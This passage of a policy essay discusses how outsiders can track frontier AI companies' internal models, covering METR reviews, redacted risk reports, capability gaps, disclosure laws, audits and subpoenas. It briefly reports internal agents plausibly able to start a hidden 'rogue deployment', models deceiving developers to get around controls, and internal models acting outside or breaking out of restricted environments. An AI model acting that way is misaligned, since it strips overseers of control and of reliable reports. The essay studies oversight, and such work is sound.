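The best outside evidence on the early steps comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going or using it to take control,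 but the conclusion still makes the opening of Apollo's scenario hard to dismiss.

### When secrecy protects the public

Researchers who find a flaw in widely used software normally tell its maker first and publish after there is a fix. METR accepts that the same can apply to AI, and that a company need not announce a dangerous ability as soon as it finds one. Thieves are also somewhat less likely to target a model they have never heard of. Another argument for secrecy is that disclosure could speed up other developers, a concern Anthropic gave as its reason for redacting METR's assessment.

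These arguments support hiding how a model works more than hiding what it can do. Publishing a training recipe would help rivals and do little for anyone else, but knowing what a model can do helps people prepare. METR's example is an image generator without safeguards that can produce a lifelike picture of any scene. People who know about it can be suspicious of pictures, while those who don't are easier for whoever controls the generator to fool. A hidden advance could therefore be dangerous even in image generation, which is about as visible as a capability can be.

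Even knowing that an ability exists can help an attacker, because it suggests that a certain line of research is worth trying. At present, the company usually decides how to weigh that risk against the public's need to know, and it also has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

The gap has varied a lot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

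That six-week figure depends on who counts as the public and when internal access is taken to begin. Only the selected organisations got Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic never put it on general sale. METR (2026) published its summary of tests on the successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got the early version of Mythos Preview. For unreleased models, METR's assessment used the day most Anthropic employees gained access as the starting date, as Brinsa notes, but a small team may have been using a model before then.

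Another way to measure the gap is to compare models of the same date. On METR's chart of Anthropic's capability index, two unreleased models share dates with released ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay calculated that this equals about three weeks of progress at the current rate of 29 points a year. This is one person's reading of a chart, and dprkay assumes that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the comparison would miss the larger gap that opens when a company has a new model internally and has released nothing like it.

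A gap in time becomes a gap in ability through simple multiplication:

gap in ability = pace of progress × delay.

The table applies this to Anthropic's index. The earlier pace is 29 points a year divided by 1.9, METR's estimate of the factor by which progress had sped up.

| Delay before release | Earlier pace (15.3 points a year) | 2026 pace (29 points a year) | If the pace doubled again |
|---|---|---|---|
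| 3 weeks | 0.9 points | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 6 weeks | 1.8 points | 3.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 3 months | 3.8 points | 7.3 points | 14.5 points |
| 7 months | 8.9 points | 16.9 points | 33.8 points |

In 2026, a three-month delay before release puts the public nearly as far behind a company's internal models as a six-month delay did before. If the pace of progress doubled again, a company would have to halve its delay to keep that gap the same, which would leave half as long to test each model. Otherwise, the public would fall further behind.

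The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. His estimate is very rough, but if companies do use far more computing power, comparing models alone understates the gap between them and ordinary users.

### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on the risks from its models, with sensitive parts removed. METR read the private version of the August 2026 report, so it could compare that version with the public one.

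In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa, who compared the two wordings, reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

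The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading because the gap between 1.97 and 2, Anthropic's own threshold, is far too small to measure. In September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A careful outsider could have combined the two statements and guessed that the speed-up was between 1.5 and 2, but would not have known that Anthropic thought it might already be over the threshold.

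The report's section on misalignment shows a similar difference. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

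In both sections, the private material was more worrying than the public material, though METR still did not conclude that a catastrophe was likely. It agreed that the automated-research risk from the models of mid-July was also low. Two sections of one report are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why readers should not assume that a redacted report gives the same picture as the full one.

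An earlier review shows how public release can help outsiders assess a model's risk. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because Opus 4.6 had by then been public for some time, METR had tested it, and nobody had reported it automating an important field. There would be no such record for a model that stays inside the company.

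Outside review is also slow. The August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR's review of the automated-research section appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that cut-off. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even the month between the cut-off and publication now seemed long. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request an external review of the report but had not done so.

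### The kink in OpenAI's chart

Outsiders can struggle to interpret even data that a company publishes in full. In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, the loss is

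L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the other common measure, is e raised to the loss. OpenAI calculated the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling 14% a year.

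According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI scaled up in several quick steps after solving the problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for about two years. It could then apply the improvements its researchers had been storing up, and it had far more chips than its earlier training runs had used. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A reader who had just learned that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research could easily attribute OpenAI's progress to a much larger speedup of the same kind.

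A backlog can produce a kink this large. Suppose research yields one unit of improvement a year for four years, but none of the improvement from the last two years reaches a finished model. The chart shows two units in four years, or half a unit a year. Over the next six months, the company releases the two stored units along with half a unit of new work. That is five units a year, ten times the old slope, although the pace of research never changed.

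gw did not claim that this is definitely what happened, but called it "the null hypothesis to beat" and complained that METR had left it out. The complaint seems fair. The backlog explains why the change was so sudden and why it came when it did, whereas help from AI agents would be expected to grow more gradually. But the explanations can both be true, since agents may have helped to clear the backlog. They also make different predictions. A backlog runs out, so the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly, unless research has become faster as well.

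OpenAI's researchers presumably know much of the answer already. gw had to work from a remark by Brockman, common knowledge in the industry and the labels on OpenAI's chart, and guessed that Astra 6.2 or an internal model with the same pretraining solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

More data would help, and Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) observed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such figures, and that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make large gains in the abilities most important for research automation without any change in its loss curve. OpenAI's test has another weakness because a model trained on more code might predict OpenAI's code better without being much better at anything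 else.

### Why release is not enough

Even if a company released every model immediately, outsiders who tested them might not learn how good the models were at research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* that the research abilities of even public models are becoming harder to measure.

METR's best-known measure is the length of the longest tasks a model can complete. Evaluators need tasks that the model sometimes fails to find this length. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices on a more open-ended task.

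Tests need harder tasks as models improve. In METR's original data, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every four months, or eightfold in a year. To keep up, a test whose hardest task takes a person 24 hours would need one that takes 192 hours a year later, or almost five working weeks. Someone has to design each task, and skilled people have to complete it so that METR knows how long it takes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could create enough new software tasks to keep up through the end of 2026.

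METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models were weaker at these. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tests are closer to a senior researcher's work, but experts have to mark the answers, which is slow, and they may disagree.

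Poor measurement can make AI look stronger than it is as well as weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found. Shorter lengths are to be expected in real projects, which have unclear goals and depend on things nobody wrote down. The comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but it gives some reason to doubt that whatever companies keep inside must be more alarming than what the public can see.

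As testing gets harder, evaluators rely more on the developer for information. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Customers cannot get most of this information by using a released model.

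### The encryption warning

In December 2026 the public learned of a dangerous ability that two companies and the American government already knew about. Much of the internet's security depends on cryptography built on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had made the discoveries "in recent months", promptly told the government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

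The first public warning had come from the government three days earlier. In a notice, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But in a separate statement that day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

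Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms or said how badly the discoveries weaken them, so people online guessed. Some feared that the most widely used forms of encryption were completely broken and that banks had only days or weeks, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026). A different paper that Anthropic had recently published added to the confusion. It described theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer "post-quantum" algorithms, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, and the government was now urging everyone to move to post-quantum standards faster. The companies had to explain that the secret findings were unrelated to that paper and did not affect those standards.

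There is a good case for how the companies behaved. The weaknesses had always existed, so someone else could have found them, and finding them early gives defenders time. Publishing the methods would have let attackers use them immediately. The warning was useful without those details because the advice is to switch to the new standards regardless of which old algorithm is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The American government had also issued its own warning about the same discoveries, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on the companies' word.

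But the secrecy also harmed the people it was meant to protect. A bank with a thousand systems to replace cannot tell which are most exposed, so it doesn't know where to start. The unreleased models are also a more valuable target now, because a thief who stole one might rediscover the weaknesses. The companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were strengthening safeguards on both internal and commercial models.

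Anthropic and OpenAI are also keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so nobody outside can work out how long the warning took. The delay could matter even if no attacker can use the weaknesses yet, because spies can record encrypted messages today and store them until they can read them. If the affected algorithms protect messages, switching to new algorithms in 2027 won't protect what people sent in the meantime.

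## How could outsiders see internal progress?

Most proposals for monitoring internal progress would have companies reveal what their models can do and how fast the models are improving, without revealing how they were built. Existing laws require a small part of this disclosure.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act treats internal models in almost the same way. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European rules come from the AI Act and the code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

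| Law | What triggers a duty for internal models | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Extensive internal use triggers a risk review. Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use are normally due every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | The company's general safety framework and, from 2027, yearly totals of serious incidents |
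| RAISE Act | Nearly the same | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The company's general safety framework |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, putting a model into service for the company's own use | EU regulators | Summaries, if publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk |

Both state laws also require a company to publish a report on each new model, but only when it makes the model available to someone else. Until then, the public can read how the company says it generally manages the risks of internal use, but not which models it is using.

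The summaries sent to California's emergency office are exempt from the state's public records law. The office can share incident reports and employees' complaints with the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. The yearly public totals also leave them out. A few officials in that office may therefore be the only people who read them.

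### Where the duties run out

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how these laws apply to a model that never leaves the company. Neither state law defines "extensively". A company could go from a few researchers trying a model to most of its staff relying on it, without any obvious day on which the duty to review the risks began.

The European rules are even less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, because companies connect them to tools and other software. But the same recital exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product to others and do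 not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a research agent is essential to providing a future product.

The code's detailed reports on individual models are also due only when a model goes on the market. For models a company keeps internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a general description of the company's procedures, plus reports of any serious incidents. No regulator or court has yet settled whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. If it does, the detailed reports should be due for internal models too.

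Outsiders can also miss progress made between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. Three months is also a long time between reports when a company's models are improving twice as fast as before.

Regulators cannot ask about a model they do not know exists. Kwon and Casper describe the section on disclosure by large developers in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as a register that companies must renew every two years. It identifies the companies but not their internal models. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) suggested that developers notify the American government of training runs above a certain size. Officials would then know that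 a model was coming before anyone had used it.

Incident reports arrive faster, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but California defines an incident narrowly. Most kinds of incident count only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 injured nobody and happened during an evaluation, so the company might have had an argument for not reporting it.

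### Measuring how much research AI does

None of these laws explicitly requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI. Several ways to measure this exist, but each can be misleading.

The most direct measure is the share of research work that AI does or leads. It can show people losing their central role before the models improve much, but it becomes hard to interpret as it approaches 100%. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast; at 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast. The rise from 90% to 99% would therefore multiply the pace as much as the rise from zero to 90% did, but it would look small on a chart. A company could also lower its reported share by having an employee approve each plan and counting the work as led by a person.

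The computing power a company gives to AI-led research shows how far managers trust AI with a scarce resource. Companies track their chips closely, so this figure is harder to fake, but they could still attribute an agent's experiment to whoever requested it. Even an honest figure can be misleading, because a poor agent wastes chips and a better one may need fewer.

METR proposed a related measure, the ratio of research spending on computing to research spending on staff. The ratio should rise as AI replaces researchers, and it can be calculated from ordinary accounts. But it also rises when chips become more expensive. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, its ratio is 4. A 30% rise in chip prices, like the rise in rental prices in early 2026, would increase the ratio to 5.2 without any extra automation.

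Surveys of time saved are easy to run and can pick up changes that no accounting system records. Brinsa describes how Anthropic's staff gave their estimate of a twelvefold speed-up by reacting with emojis in Slack. METR, which had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, recommended framing the questions differently and noted that people find them hard to answer accurately. Even with better surveys, staff would have a conflict of interest, because they may know which answer would trigger expensive safeguards. Saving time also doesn't necessarily speed up progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

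Index scores for unreleased models are the best single guide to the pace of progress because they measure results rather than effort. But a company could leave out its strongest model or limit its reasoning time during tests to look slower, or train its models for the benchmarks to impress investors. An auditor who chose the models and test settings could prevent much of this, though the index would still miss abilities its benchmarks do not test, such as choosing a good research question.

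The internal-public gap shows how out of date the public's view of AI capabilities is. A company could make the gap look smaller by counting a preview for a few customers as a release, or by restricting a new model to a small team and measuring the gap only from when other employees get access. Even a real reduction isn't always good, since a company can shorten the gap by cutting back its safety tests.

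These measures have different weaknesses, so it would be hard to manipulate them all without creating contradictions. If a company reported little AI-led research while its computing bill per researcher and its index scores were rising fast, an auditor would know to investigate the discrepancy. The definitions would have to stay the same from year to year, or the company could explain away any contradiction as a change in method.

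Even so, all of these measures could stay flat while a company gave its AI more authority. Researchers call it a handoff when people let AI systems make important decisions or trust them with the power to do serious damage. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published on 23 November 2026, Apollo Research called for policymakers to have immediate visibility into handoffs. A company could report which decisions its AI makes without human review, such as starting a large training run or giving another agent access to a system. It would also need to report how long people spend on each review, because someone who approves 500 requests a day has too little time to judge each one.

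### Ways to get the information

Public reports reach the most people, but the company chooses what goes into them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's public claim in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed would probably comply, since it matched the company's central estimate. The rule deters lying much more than it deters true statements that leave out the uncertainty.

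Companies can put more detail into a confidential report to government, because rivals will not see it. But both state laws require only summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for officials to check them. At American nuclear power plants, by contrast, inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

Outside auditors can check a company's claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that cover the whole company, including internal models, security and how managers make safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best practice of early 2026. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but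 nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

METR's assessment of Anthropic had some features of the second level, such as internal data and staff interviews. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact non-public information before METR published its findings. The agreement let METR disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, although METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

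A mandatory audit would stop a company from refusing access to an auditor who had criticised it. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. For example, an audit of Anthropic might expire once the company's index had risen by five points, which would take about nine weeks at its 2026 pace. Few organisations could repeat a deep audit that often. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, which would gain influence if audits became standard, though that is no reason to think the proposal is wrong.

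Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has hidden from its auditors. SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, but its protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who noticed that agents were running most of a research team might not be protected. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

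CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a secure line to a government body for employees who see a company breaking its safety commitments or threatening national security. It also suggests that payments may be appropriate, because whistleblowing can end a career. Even with these measures, an employee has to recognise that something is wrong, which is difficult when automation increases a little each week and all their colleagues regard it as normal.

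Legislators can demand documents that a company does not want to hand over, but so far they have mostly written letters. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving internal research models, TNW counted two letters from the Senate and three from the House, but no hearing, subpoena or new rule. Everything Congress asked about had come from the companies' own blog posts. Rep. Casar's office later said that Anthropic had left most of his questions at least partly unanswered. One was how often an internal model had acted outside its restricted environment in the past year. In a follow-up letter, the office asked Anthropic to publish METR's review of the incidents in full.

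The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks Congress should want the unredacted assessment and whatever else Anthropic and its chief executive know. METR's table of redacted evidence would help investigators decide what to request.

The main argument against a subpoena is that Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and if Congress then seized the material, other companies might refuse to admit auditors. But the threat of a subpoena could make a voluntary audit look like the easier option, especially if Congress demanded records from every leading developer and not only the most open one.

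Evidence obtained by subpoena could also be hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Congress would need technical staff to make sense of the evidence, and even then might end up with the same wide range of estimates.

### Preparing the public without helping rivals

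Anthropic says it redacted details because they could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its profits would give the same one, so outsiders need some way to judge which details are dangerous to publish.

One test for disclosure is whether the information would help the public more than it would help a rival. A new training method clearly fails this test, but an estimate that AI has doubled the pace of research mostly passes. Such an estimate might encourage a rival to invest more in automation, but OpenAI was already pursuing that goal and publishing data about it. Information about bottlenecks that might slow further progress is harder to judge, because governments need it to estimate how much time is left and rivals could use it to decide where to spend.

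Tiered disclosure is meant to deal with such cases by giving different people different amounts of detail. CSET suggests that the public should learn how companies want their models to behave, how they manage risks, and who has access to the most powerful capabilities. A government body would receive more sensitive information about capabilities and incidents, and pass it to agencies that could act on it. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose redacted audit reports for the public and full ones for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

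Something like this already happens on a small scale. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received an internal review of the report and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of faster research. It could also use five redacted passages it had seen for a previous review (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The arrangement did not require Anthropic to show the same material to a public authority.

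Tiers are the best available compromise for details such as bottlenecks, but how well they work depends heavily on who is in the middle tier. Officials who learn that a company is close to automating its research may prepare safeguards, but they may also urge the company to go faster so that another country does not get there first. A government could also use its private knowledge to gain control of the technology, which would make it more likely that a small group seizes power. Sharing the reports with legislators from both parties and with more than one agency would reduce that danger, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely. CSET itself warns that too much government secrecy could lead to mistrust between countries.

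Companies could also publish sensitive details after a delay. When AI research moves quickly, a training method may be of little use to rivals after a year, but outsiders could still use the old evidence to check whether METR's judgement had been sound. SB 53 already requires developers to keep, for five years, unredacted versions of the documents they publish under the law. It does not require them to release those versions later, so legislators would have to add that requirement.

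### Demonstrations to officials

An official can receive every number in a confidential report and still not grasp what the report means, and a demonstration can help. In 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory used a cyber attack to wreck a large diesel generator. The film of the machine shaking and pouring out smoke showed clearly that computer code could destroy physical equipment, which few people would have learned from reading the code.

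Research automation is harder to film. One option is to give last year's agent and this year's the same small research problem, with equal computing power and one working day, and have an independent expert explain how their results differ. Officials would not need to understand the research to see that one agent got stuck while the other produced a better model.

A company can also easily rig a demonstration by rehearsing the task or showing only the one success out of 50 attempts. Officials should let an outside expert choose the problem on the day and should see every attempt. Even then, one afternoon cannot show how reliable an agent is over a month, so a demonstration works better as an introduction to the measurements than as a replacement for them.

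The same performance could impress investors, a risk Christiano also weighed when deciding whether to publish test results for AI agents. But by late 2026 investors already knew what coding agents could earn, so another demonstration would probably change their plans less than it would change the views of a legislator who had never used a coding agent.

Private demonstrations would keep investors away but would not stop governments from racing one another. The choice of what to show may help more. Showing an agent complete a week of research in a day would warn officials, but it would also advertise the technology. A re-enactment of agents breaking out of their restricted environment would teach officials about the danger and excite investors less.
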